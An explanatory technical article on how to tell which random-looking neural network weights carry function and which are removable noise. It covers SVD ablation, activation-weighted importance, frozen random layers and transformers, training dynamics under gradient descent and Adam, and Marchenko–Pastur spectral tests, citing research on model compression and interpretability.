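# How to tell random-looking neural network weights that matter from noise that can be removed

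## What it means for a random-looking weight to matter

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a vector x of n numbers, called activations, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W, a grid of numbers with m rows and n columns. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to Wx (often plus a constant vector, the bias) and passes the resulting m numbers to the next layer. These matrices store most of what the network has learned.

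Before training, a program fills each weight matrix with random numbers. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) drew every initial weight of their image classifiers independently from a uniform distribution and set every bias to zero. The program then trains the network by gradient descent. It measures the error, or loss, on a small batch of examples (32 images in their case), works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

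The finished matrix is therefore the starting draw plus all the training steps. If the steps add up to something small or simple compared with the starting draw, most of the matrix still looks like the random numbers it began as. Thamm and colleagues found a large random part left over from initialization, with a few learned pieces on top. The random part can sometimes be removed, but not always.

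### Taking a matrix apart

To ask whether part of a matrix matters, one needs a way to cut the matrix into parts. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term σuvᵀ is a singular component with an input direction v, an output direction u and a nonnegative size σ, called the singular value. Given an activation x, the component computes vᵀx, the amount of x that lies along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs that much of u. The v's all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. Each term has rank one, which means its outputs all lie along a single line.

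Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Its singular values are 3 and 1.

- The component with σ = 3 has v = u = (1, 1)/√2. Written out as a matrix, all four of its entries are 1.5.
- The component with σ = 1 has v = (1, −1)/√2 and u = (−1, 1)/√2. Written out, its rows are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5).

The two components add up to the original matrix. The input (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which comes entirely from the component with σ = 3, and the input (1, −1) gives (−1, 1), which comes entirely from the component with σ = 1. To remove a component, one sets its singular value to zero and multiplies the factors back together, as Staats, Thamm and Rosenow do in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024). Removing the component with σ = 1 leaves a 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 1.5, which sends (1, −1) to zero.

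### Looking random and being used

Whether a component looks random depends only on its numerical values. To test this, one computes a statistic and compares it with what random numbers would give. For example, one can compare a matrix's singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution expected for a large matrix with independent random entries. A component is noise-like if a stated test cannot distinguish it from random numbers, regardless of what the component does.

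Whether a network uses a component depends on the component's weights, the inputs and the other layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes two ways in which working weights can have no effect on the network's output for a given input. The activations may be perpendicular to the weights' input directions, so the weights produce zero. Or the weights may produce a nonzero signal, but the next neuron receives a negative input and is of a kind that outputs zero for any negative input. Inspecting the weight matrix alone would not reveal either case.

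People merge the question of whether weights look random with the question of whether the network needs them, because the answers often agree. Thamm and colleagues use randomness as a "zero information hypothesis" and look for learned information where that hypothesis fails. But they caution that a match with random-matrix predictions is "no guarantee that no information was learned". Their example is a student network that learns to copy a teacher network whose weights are random. A perfect student with the teacher's architecture passes every randomness test, yet it needs its weights to do what the teacher does.

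So all four combinations occur:

- Looks structured, and the network uses it: the largest tenth of the singular values in the language model Pythia, whose removal damaged prediction for every type of matrix that Staats and colleagues tried.
- Looks structured, and the network does not use it: a component with a huge singular value whose input direction is perpendicular to every activation the tester feeds in.
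- Looks random, and the network does not use it: the smallest fifth of the singular values in an ordinarily trained image classifier, which Staats and colleagues set to zero with negligible loss of accuracy.
- Looks random, and the network uses it: a layer frozen at its random starting values while the layers after it learn to work with what it puts out.

The difficult case is a network that depends on random weights, and there is direct evidence that this happens. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers of the same shape, one in full and one with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The full network reached 53.5% accuracy on a ten-class problem, and the frozen one reached 46%. They then zeroed singular values in those two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing.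 A random matrix can pass features on in a form that later layers recover, and Staats and colleagues think those later layers come to depend on small details of the signal.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found something similar in transformers, the architecture behind language models. They froze the query and key matrices, which determine how much each position in a text draws on each earlier one, and trained the rest. The model still retrieved the right value from a list of pairs 97% of the time, against 100% for a fully trained model. Its log perplexity (average prediction error, lower is better) was 3.16 against 3.05 on one text collection and 3.07 against 2.78 on another. The random matrices probably contributed to the retrieval result, because a variant whose random mixing pattern ignored the input scored only 11%. The two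 variants also differ in other ways, including how they encode position, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the matrices.

### How much comes out of a singular component

The obvious shortcut is to rank components by singular value and drop the smallest. A short calculation shows what this leaves out.

For one activation x, the component σuvᵀ puts out σ(vᵀx)u. Since u has length one, the squared length of that output is σ²(vᵀx)². Averaging over the activations that actually arrive gives

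expected squared output = σ² vᵀCv, where C = E[xxᵀ].

C is the uncentred second moment of the activations, which is the average of the pairwise products of their entries, with no mean subtracted. The singular value is one factor, and the other is vᵀCv, the average squared size of the activations along v, which depends entirely on the data.

In the 2×2 example, suppose C has rows (13, −12) and (−12, 13). Then vᵀCv is 1 for the component with σ = 3 and 25 for the component with σ = 1. Their expected squared outputs are 9 × 1 = 9 and 1 × 25 = 25, so the component with the smaller singular value contributes nearly three times as much. Because the u's are perpendicular, these contributions sum to the layer's total expected squared output, 34.

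Because C is uncentred, vᵀCv equals the variance of the activations along v plus the square of their mean along v. If every activation has the same large value along v, the variance is zero, but the component still outputs a constant vector that works like a bias, and removing the component removes that vector. A centred covariance matrix, such as the one Staats and colleagues compare with singular vectors when they look for learned features, would score that direction at zero. The reached subspace is the span of the directions along which activations vary or have a non-zero mean. A component whose v is perpendicular to that subspace outputs zero, however large its σ.

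*BALF* (2025), a compression method, points out that plain SVD treats all directions of the weights alike, although errors along directions with large activations distort the output far more. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of shrinking the language model LLaMA-7B by 20%. Each component that stays takes m + n stored numbers, so a 20% saving requires removing 60% of a square matrix's components. Cutting the smallest singular values of each weight matrix destroyed the model, raising its perplexity on a standard text collection from 5.68 to 20,061. When each matrix was first weighted by its activations and the smallest singular values of that product were cut instead, perplexity rose only to 7.94. The second method removes components of the weighted matrix, not of W itself, but the comparison still shows that a small σ is not enough to make a component of W safe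 to remove.

Still, σ² vᵀCv measures only a component's contribution to one layer's output. In *Zero Sum SVD*, Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), using the same matrix C up to a scale factor, argue that even a small error at the layer's output does not directly capture the effect on the loss. Later layers may amplify a small signal or have little response to a large one. If the score is zero, removing the component does not change the loss on the inputs used to compute C, but a positive score does not show whether removing it would matter.

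### Load-bearing and disposable

The claim that a component "matters" is incomplete until the tester chooses four things: a set of inputs, a measure D of how far two outputs differ, a tolerance ε for that difference, and something to put in the component's place.

Suppose a component A of the weights W is replaced with B, and D measures the difference between the original output f(x; W) and the new output f(x; W − A + B). The component is load-bearing if D, averaged over the inputs, exceeds a threshold ε, and disposable otherwise. Setting B = 0 removes the component without replacing it. Changing B, D, the inputs or ε can change whether the component counts as load-bearing.

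Whether a weight appears to matter depends on the inputs used to test it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed from a 7-billion-parameter language model the weight directions along which the loss, averaged over a large body of text, curves least. The model recited far less memorized text and got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but its logical reasoning held up and improved on some tasks. Someone who tested it only on logic puzzles would have concluded that those directions could be discarded, even though removing them hurt arithmetic. Compression methods face the same problem. As *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) describes, they typically estimate activations from one fixed calibration set and then apply the same cut to every input.

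The rest of the network also has to stay fixed. Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from the language model BERT after fine-tuning it on a question-answering task, and accuracy dropped sharply. When they removed the same tenth before fine-tuning, final accuracy did not change measurably. They conclude that small singular values become important through fine-tuning. That may be right, but when removal comes first, fine-tuning can also adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

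The choice of output measure also affects which weights appear to matter, and it is easier to overlook. A language model's last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final activations into logits, one score per possible next token. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the activations along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and compared this with random alterations of the same length. In all ten models, the logits moved less than under the random alterations, but the predicted probabilities changed several times more. This happens because logit distance counts all of the tens of thousands of tokens equally, though nearly all of them are very unlikely to come next. If "cup" and "glass" are the two likely candidates, a small shift between their scores changes the prediction, while an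 equal shift between two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect. A tester who measures only logit distance can therefore judge a component removable when its effect on the probabilities would show that it matters.

Xu also shows that a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss, a concentration that an average can obscure. When rare failures are serious, the worst case over the inputs is a better criterion than the mean.

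There is no natural place to set the tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues describe importance as a continuous scale, on which a shorter description of the network leaves more of it out. Their small language model has a loss of 2.71, which rises to 2.94 when they keep, on each input, only the parts that their method marks as needed to any degree. This increase of 0.23 is substantial, because the original model had already reached 2.94 with 12% of its training compute.

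The result of removing a weight also depends on what replaces it. Zero is the usual choice, but it isn't neutral. In one case study, Bushnaq and colleagues removed nearly all the active output parts of an attention layer, and the probability of the correct token fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the single part they had spared essentially destroyed the prediction, probably, they think, because that part sets the typical size of the activations. A constant might well have had the same effect as that part. Xu replaces a component of the activations with its average over separate documents, which removes only what differed between documents. Another option is to restore the weights from before training. Thamm and colleagues did this with one layer of a network whose weights had barely changed in training. The trained layer looked random by every statistic they tried, but accuracy fell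 from 50.4% to 42.3%, so the layer held something that its initial weights did not.

The definition applies to whatever one removes at once, and testing components one at a time does not establish whether they matter as a group. For example, when two components push the output in opposite directions, removing either one alone can matter even if removing both does not.

### Who needs to know

People who compress models want to delete as much as possible, and their more serious mistake is deleting a random-looking matrix that carries features. People who read mechanisms from weights can also go wrong by keeping noise, because they will then explain accidental patterns as if they served a function. If they discard a random layer that carries features, they can't make sense of the layers after it. The problem is most acute in parameter decomposition, which writes the weights as a sum of simple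 parts, few of them needed on any one input, and so must assign every random-looking weight to some part. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains a function to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of each part must be kept for each input.

Five kinds of test can help show whether a random-looking weight matters. Spectral statistics come first because they require only the weights. Ablation removes a component and measures how much worse the network performs. Resampling replaces the component with a fresh random draw that has the same statistics, which tests whether the network depends on the exact values or only on those statistics. Attribution uses gradients to estimate a component's effect without removing anything. Masking tests, which are part of parameter decomposition, switch off many parts at once, wholly or partly, and check that the output is preserved.

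## How a random matrix can carry features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. Suppose a layer has to pass on N features, and its weight matrix R has d rows and N columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The layer's input is a vector f with a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The output Rf is the sum of the columns of R for the features that are present. Although these columns are random rather than fitted to the features, a later layer can usually recover from Rf which features were present.

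### Reading a feature back out

Write rᵢ for column i. To read feature i, the later layer measures how much of the output lies along rᵢ:

rᵢᵀRf = (rᵢᵀrᵢ)fᵢ + the sum of (rᵢᵀrⱼ)fⱼ over every other feature j.

The first term is the signal. Its factor rᵢᵀrᵢ is the sum of the squares of d entries. Each square averages 1/d, so the sum is about 1. The other terms are interference, the small overlaps between features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular. Each overlap rᵢᵀrⱼ is a sum of d products of independent numbers. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1/d × 1/d = 1/d², so the sum has variance 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) gives the same figure for random vectors of length one. At d = 768, a common width for small language models, 1/√d is 0.036, which puts two random columns about 88 degrees apart.

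The entries of RᵀR are these products. The diagonal entries are near 1 and the rest are near 0, so multiplying the output by Rᵀ approximately recovers f.

The error in a readout depends on how many features are present at once. Each present feature adds its own random overlap to the readout, and because the overlaps are as often negative as positive, their variances add. With k features present, the interference on one readout has a standard deviation of about √(k/d), which is 0.14 for 20 features and d = 1,000. The readout is then about 1 for a present feature and about 0 for an absent one, give or take 0.14. If the later layer counts anything above 0.5 as present, it wrongly counts an absent feature about once in 5,000 times, or about twice per input if there are 10,000 features in all.

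If 200 features are present instead of 20, with the same total number of features, the interference rises to 0.45. About 13% of the absent features then read above 0.5, and these roughly 1,300 false alarms make the readout useless. A random matrix can therefore carry far more features than it has outputs only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of features as linearly represented with interference ε if each feature has a read-off vector whose dot product with the activations is within ε of the feature's true value on every input. When feature directions are nearly perpendicular, they can serve as their own read-off vectors, as the columns rᵢ do above. Meeting this bound on every input is demanding. In the example with 20 features present, the typical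 error is 0.14, but the largest error among 10,000 readouts will usually be more than 0.5.

RᵀR is also close to the identity only entry by entry, not as a whole. If R has 10,000 columns and 1,000 rows, it sends at least 9,000 mutually perpendicular directions in the feature space to zero. An input with thousands of features present can lie mostly along these directions, and then no later layer can recover it.

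### How wide the layer has to be

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers the general case. For any N points, in a space of any dimension, and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, some linear map sends the points into d dimensions, with d of order (log N)/ε². The map multiplies every distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Narayan (2026) explains why a matrix of independent normal entries with variance 1/d does this with high probability in *Deck 9*, a set of lecture slides on random embeddings.

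The chance that a random matrix distorts a given distance by more than ε falls exponentially as dε² grows. N points have about N²/2 distances between them, so d only has to grow with the logarithm of N to keep the chance of distorting any of them that much small. Going from a thousand points to a million doubles the required d. This requirement does not depend on the points' original dimension or their positions, so the matrix can be drawn without seeing the data.

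Narayan also gives a result that doesn't require sparsity. If the inputs fill a subspace of k dimensions, a random matrix with d of order k/ε² rows preserves the length of every vector in that subspace to within the same factor. For a layer, k is the dimension of the subspace the inputs reach, and a random layer with sufficiently more than k outputs loses nothing. Narayan adds that the important condition is that no nonzero vector in the subspace is mapped to zero, and that too much stretching is acceptable. The same holds in a network, because a later layer can undo uneven stretching but can't restore a direction that was mapped to zero.

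A random layer can compute with features as well as carry them. One example is a layer with random normal weights, no bias, and ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. You can tell whether features 1 and 2 are both present by taking the average output of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracting the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs.

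If only feature 1 is present, each neuron receives just its weight for feature 1, so the difference between the two groups' averages is about zero. If both features are present, the two weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, giving averages of about 0.80 and 0.33 for weights of variance 1. Hänni and colleagues prove that one random layer supports this readout for every pair of features at once, as long as the inputs are sparse, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Their theorem covers only on-or-off features, and it gives the scaling of the error but not the width a practical layer needs.

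### What training leaves of the starting draw

So far the matrix has kept its initial random values. In an ordinary network, training changes the matrix, but plain gradient descent can change it only in certain directions.

Take a linear layer y = Wx and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The gradient with respect to W is then

∂L/∂W = δxᵀ,

a matrix whose every row is a multiple of the input x. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) builds a training method on this fact and points out that it holds for any fully connected layer, with x as that layer's input and δ as the error that comes back from the next one. Now let v be a direction perpendicular to every input. One training step of size η changes Wv by −ηδ(xᵀv), which is zero. However long training lasts, Wv keeps the value it had in the starting draw.

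Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If λ is the decay rate, the part of the weights that acts on v after t steps is

Wₜv = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ W₀v.

With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, a weight that multiplies zero on every training input keeps 37% of its initial size after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. Such a weight can be removed at any size without changing the network's outputs on those inputs.

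The argument depends on the subspace that the inputs reach, including their mean. If a corner pixel is black in every training image and black is stored as 0, the gradient for its weights is always zero and training never changes them. If black is stored as −1, the pixel still never varies, but the gradient is no longer zero, so training changes the weights.

Weights that have no effect on the training data can still affect the network's output on other inputs. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks trained on data confined to a subspace, with the first layer trained by gradient descent and the second layer fixed. The first-layer weight components orthogonal to the subspace keep their initial values, so the output still responds to input changes in those directions. If the dimensions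 outside the subspace greatly outnumber the neurons, a small change in one of these directions is enough to flip the network's answer on a normal input. Removing these weight components doesn't affect the output on the data and makes the network more robust. In the paper, smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights give a similar improvement.

Real data rarely lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 86 directions hold 90% of the variance of MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and 153 hold 95%. The remaining directions still receive a little gradient, so the weights along them drift slowly. In deeper layers, the inputs also change as earlier layers train, so they may reach a direction at the start of training that they no longer reach at the end. The exact argument therefore applies best to a first layer.

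Inside the reached subspace, gradient descent changes the weights but does not have to cancel the random values already there. If later layers can learn to use the outputs of those random weights, the loss falls anyway. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in one setting, a wide network with no nonlinear functions, trained by gradient descent with weight decay. While the error is falling fast, the first layer stays within a fixed distance of its random starting weights, as shrunk by the decay. That distance does not grow with the layer's width, but the overall magnitude of the starting weights does, so a wide enough layer is still almost entirely the original random matrix. Throughout this phase, the layer passes on every direction of the data without stretching or shrinking any of them much.

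Weight decay shrinks the rest of the same draw, which acts on directions that never appear in the data, until it is negligible. In this proof, one random matrix therefore contains both a random channel and removable noise. The proof is about linear networks, and practical networks differ from them in many ways.

### Where Adam breaks the argument

Most large networks are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that always arrive in the ratio 1 to 3. Its gradient is then always a multiple of (1, 3), so plain gradient descent never changes the weights along the perpendicular direction (3, −1). Adam rescales the two entries separately, so its first step is the same size in both, along (1, 1) or its opposite. Since (1, 1) · (3, −1) = 2, which is not zero, this step does change the weights along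 (3, −1).

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) explains that when the space of weights is rotated, the path of gradient descent rotates with it, but Adam's path does not. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures this effect on a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam arrived at by about a third of its size, but left the result of gradient descent unchanged to within rounding error. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs did not change Adam's result.

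The black pixel's weights still receive no gradient update, because their gradient is exactly zero and stays zero when divided by any scale. The problem arises for unreached directions that mix several inputs, as nearly all of them do in a hidden layer.

*Subspace Networks* (2025) argues that the leak shrinks over time under AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. It derives that when the gradients stay in a subspace, the updates become increasingly confined to it and the weights outside it fade. The leak at each step depends on how unequal Adam's scaling factors are, and is zero when they are all equal. In the example above, the gradients differ by a factor of three at every step, so the scaling factors can't be assumed equal. Anyone with a copy of the starting weights can check how the weights outside the subspace changed by comparing Wv before and after training for directions v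 that the activations do not reach.

### Networks that work with random weights

The derivations so far show that a random channel is possible. In several experiments, researchers have tried to build one by freezing random weights and training only the parts of the network around them.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all the inner layers of a transformer at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn each token into a vector at the start, and the unembedding at the end. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these models reached a median accuracy of 100% over ten random draws on adding numbers modulo 199, retrieving a value from a list, adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance.

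Width made a large difference, as one would expect if interference is the limit. At a width of 16, accuracy fell to 1.3% on modular addition and 7.5% on retrieval. A fully trained model of the same width scored 97.2% on modular addition but only 12% on retrieval. A narrow model therefore has other handicaps on retrieval, and the modular addition result is better evidence that interference is the limit.

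When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, accuracy on unseen modular additions was 0.4%. The embeddings also had to be trained, and they learned to place the inputs in a small part of the space where the random layers already did something close to the task. On modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variance of the embedded inputs, compared with 42% in a fully trained model.

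The same models did badly on tasks that need many dimensions at once. They memorized 4.5% of a table of arbitrary associations, while fully trained models memorized 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 with about 10 million trained parameters had a loss of 2.64. The best fully trained models reached 1.35, and a fully trained model of width 32 with 0.7 million parameters did about as well as the random model.

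A single random matrix preserves distances, but in a random transformer the distortion builds up with depth. Dong and colleagues repeated the addition task with random transformers and found that accuracy was 100% at two layers, 24% at eight and 23% at sixteen. They propose that the vectors for different tokens grow more alike as they pass through random layers, until they are too similar for later layers to separate. On ordinary text, their measure of this similarity was 25 times higher at 32 layers than at two. A different design that keeps its random mixing close to the identity and trains the layers in between stayed at 100% accuracy at every depth.

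Which matrices are random also matters. Dong and colleagues' model that came close to a fully trained one on language had only its query and key matrices frozen. On a memorization test, that model got 69% of the associations right, while one with frozen feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) got 19%. The second model had little more than half as many trainable weights, which accounts for some of the gap.

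Not every frozen random transformer works. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested one with six layers and a width of 5,376, using two random draws. On one yes-or-no prediction task, its training loss stayed at 0.693 for 50,000 steps, which is the loss from giving each answer a 50% probability. It learned something on copying and addition, but did worse than a small fully trained network and a frozen slice of a pretrained language model. This fits the results on depth, although the tasks and the trained parts differ too much for a direct comparison.

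Experiments with images give more direct evidence that a random layer preserves information. In *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders*, Thomas, Ramani and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to rebuild pictures from the output of an encoder with fixed random weights. Across three datasets, six output sizes and 28 ways of sampling the weights, they found that the random encoders captured the broad structure of the images, though finer detail may have been lost.

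Szorc (2025), in *Element-wise Modulation of Random Matrices for Efficient Neural Layers*, let training touch the random layer, but only lightly. Each layer computes

y = (Pᵀ(x ⊙ α)) ⊙ w + b,

where P is a fixed random matrix, ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and training sets only the scaling vectors α and w and the bias b. A three-layer network of this kind classified 91.7% of handwritten digits correctly with 3,108 trained numbers. An ordinary network of the same shape reached 97.8% with 535,818. In a further test on colour photographs, the random version did slightly better than the ordinary one (87.4% against 86.2%), but there Szorc replaced only the final classifier, and the layers that extract features from the picture were fully trained.

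Szorc found that an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, trained properly only when the decoder used the transpose of the encoder's random matrix. With a separate random matrix, training collapsed. This follows from the calculation at the start of this section, which reads feature i with the same random column rᵢ that encoded it. If the decoder uses a column r′ᵢ from a fresh draw, the signal r′ᵢᵀrᵢ is about 1/√d instead of 1, no larger than the interference. A fully trainable decoder could have learned the right directions, but this one could only rescale its random outputs. A random channel therefore needs both the random matrix and a decoder fitted to that particular draw.

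### Random directions for learned changes

Some fine-tuning methods use frozen random matrices in another way. LoRA, a standard method, keeps a pretrained weight matrix fixed and learns a low-rank correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. *PVeRA* (2025) describes a variant called VeRA, which freezes the two thin matrices, shares them across all layers and trains only vectors that scale them. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) cites such methods as evidence that a model can be adapted by training very few numbers, but argues that which numbers are trained may matter a great deal.

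*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trains a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map turns into changes to all the weights. For a very small pretrained language model learning to classify the sentiment of sentences, the list needed only about 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, or 0.43–0.62% of the number of weights it controlled (413,314). For small networks trained from scratch, the figure was 14–32%. The size of that gap means little because the two experiments differ in model, data and criterion for success.

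If the random map in these methods has independent normal entries, the resulting change to the weights is a weighted sum of random matrices, which looks almost exactly like another random matrix. This change contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, but a statistical test would have almost nothing to detect without the map.

### Whether ordinary networks depend on their random part

In all these experiments, the random weights were frozen, so the rest of the network had to use them. The results show that random weights can be enough for some tasks, but not that a network relies on what remains of its random initialization when all its weights are free to train. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training refines the mechanisms they found or produces entirely different ones.

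Some evidence suggests that ordinary training moves away from random channels. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) reconstructed images from a classifier's inner activations, and the reconstructions were better before training than after. The paper's explanation is that random weights roughly preserve all distances, as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma describes, while training discards information the classifier does not need. The frozen-layer experiment of Staats and colleagues also supports this, since a cut that severely harmed the performance of the network with frozen layers barely affected the fully trained one. Both cases involve image classifiers, which need to discard most of the information in their input. A language model has to keep much more of it, so training may be less likely to move it away from random channels.

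Finding readable features along a set of directions is weak evidence that the network itself uses those directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction is a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders in which either the directions or the pattern of their use was kept random. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 with full training, and 0.69 for predicting known properties of the input, against 0.72 with full training.

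Testing is hardest when the same matrix contains both random weights that matter and noise that can be removed. For example, a frozen random layer might have 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs but receive data that span only 200 input directions, while later layers learn to use its outputs. The part of the matrix that acts on those 200 directions carries all the information about the input that later layers receive, and the part that acts on the other 800 does nothing. Both parts come from the same random draw and have the same statistics. The singular value decomposition doesn't separate them either, because the input directions of a random matrix's singular components are random. Each has about a fifth of its squared length inside the subspace the data reach, so every component carries a little of every feature and none is pure noise. Removing only the idle part requires the activations, which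 show which directions the data reach.

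## Testing the spectrum against a random matrix

The easiest way to look for noise is to compare a weight matrix's singular values (its spectrum) with those of a random matrix of the same shape. This requires the weights but no data.

### Where a random spectrum begins and ends

Let W have m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n. (If there are more rows than columns, transpose the matrix, which leaves the singular values unchanged.) Suppose the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². Each row then has a length of about σ√n. A handful of such rows are almost perpendicular, so every singular value is close to σ√n. As the number of rows grows, the small overlaps between them add up and push the singular values apart. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of a large random matrix fill the range between

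ν₋ = σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and ν₊ = σ√n(1 + √(m/n)),

and their density inside that range is

P(ν) = (n/m) √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ²nν).

The test has four steps:

1. Compute the singular values of W.
2. Estimate σ, the standard deviation of the random part of the entries.
3. Calculate the edges ν₋ and ν₊.
4. Label every singular value between the edges as bulk and every other one as an outlier.

A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns is common in the feed-forward layers of small transformers. If σ√n = 1, the edges are 1 ± √(768/3,072), or 0.5 and 1.5. A singular value of 1.2 is then in the bulk, 1.9 is an outlier above it and 0.3 is an outlier below it. To check the units, we can use the fact that the squared singular values of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, so here they should average σ²n = 1.

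Outliers can appear below the bulk because the random spectrum of this matrix ends well above zero. Training can push a singular value into the gap by weakening the matrix's response to one direction. A square matrix has no gap because ν₋ = 0. Staats and colleagues point out that a square random matrix already shrinks many directions almost to zero, so one more small singular value means little. In a rectangular matrix, every direction starts with a substantial singular value, so lowering one changes its weight relative to the others. Staats and colleagues found outliers below the bulk in Llama's key and value matrices, which are rectangular.

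The edges are exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite random matrix, the largest singular value fluctuates around ν₊ according to the Tracy–Widom distribution. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) raises the upper edge so that a purely random matrix exceeds it only 10% of the time. In the example, this moves the edge from 1.5 to about 1.5015. Even with this correction, about 20 matrices in a model with 200 purely random ones would exceed the edge by chance.

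### Estimating the noise level

Both edges are proportional to σ, so any error in σ moves both. In an untrained network, σ is known from the initialization. Training adds learned components, and weight decay shrinks the random ones, so the tester has to estimate σ from the trained matrix.

The simplest estimate of σ is the standard deviation of all the entries, which Staats and colleagues use for BERT, Pythia and Llama. This counts the learned components as noise. Suppose outliers hold 20% of the sum of squared singular values in the 768 × 3,072 matrix, and the true bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The estimate of σ is then too high by a factor of √(1/0.8) = 1.12, which puts the edges at 0.56 and 1.68. The test therefore misses learned components between 1.5 and 1.68 and wrongly flags random ones between 0.5 and 0.56 as outliers. Because of this error, a few singular values just below the lower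 edge are weak evidence of learning.

Other methods try to keep the outliers out of the estimate. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) sorts the singular values, ignores the top and bottom 20%, and compares the rest with what the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts at each rank. If γₖ is the observed value at rank k and pₖ is the prediction for σ√n = 1, the estimate of σ√n is

Σpₖγₖ / Σpₖ².

Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve and adds the curves into a smooth density. The estimate of σ is the value whose Marchenko–Pastur density best fits this smooth density.

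Nishikawa and colleagues compared these two methods on three kinds of image classifier. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on colour photographs, they counted 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values with BEMA and 260 with Gaussian broadening. In most other layers the counts were closer. When they removed the singular values below each method's threshold from all layers of a small convolutional network, accuracy was 76.3% with both methods. The choice of method seems to matter little for such networks, but Nishikawa and colleagues deliberately used models whose spectra fit the Marchenko–Pastur law fairly well.

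Anyone who copies a formula should check what σ stands for. Nishikawa and colleagues introduce σ² as the variance of the entries but write the upper edge as σ(1 + √(m/n)), without the factor √n. Their formulas work if σ is instead the entries' standard deviation multiplied by √n, which is what a direct fit to the singular values gives. Using the standard deviation alone would make the edge too small by a factor of √n, or about 55 for n = 3,072.

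Normalization also matters in Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. They estimate the noise variance as

σ̂² = median(s²)/(1 + γ),

where s runs over the singular values and γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. They describe this as approximate and say that the exact median differs slightly. For a square matrix the difference is large. The median of s² for a random square matrix is 0.653σ²n, so the correct divisor is 0.653, but the rule divides by 2. The estimate is about a third of the true value.

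The usual upper edge for s², written in terms of γ, is σ̂²(1 + √γ)². In a random square matrix with σ√n = 1, the median rule puts the edge for s at 1.14, although the bulk ends at 2. About 31% of the singular values then count as outliers, even though the matrix is pure noise. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 1,290 outliers. The query and value matrices of LLaMA-2-7B are this size, and Dewage and colleagues report averages of 1,519 outliers for the query matrices and 1,392 for the value matrices. If they used this edge, a random matrix of the same size would produce most of each count.

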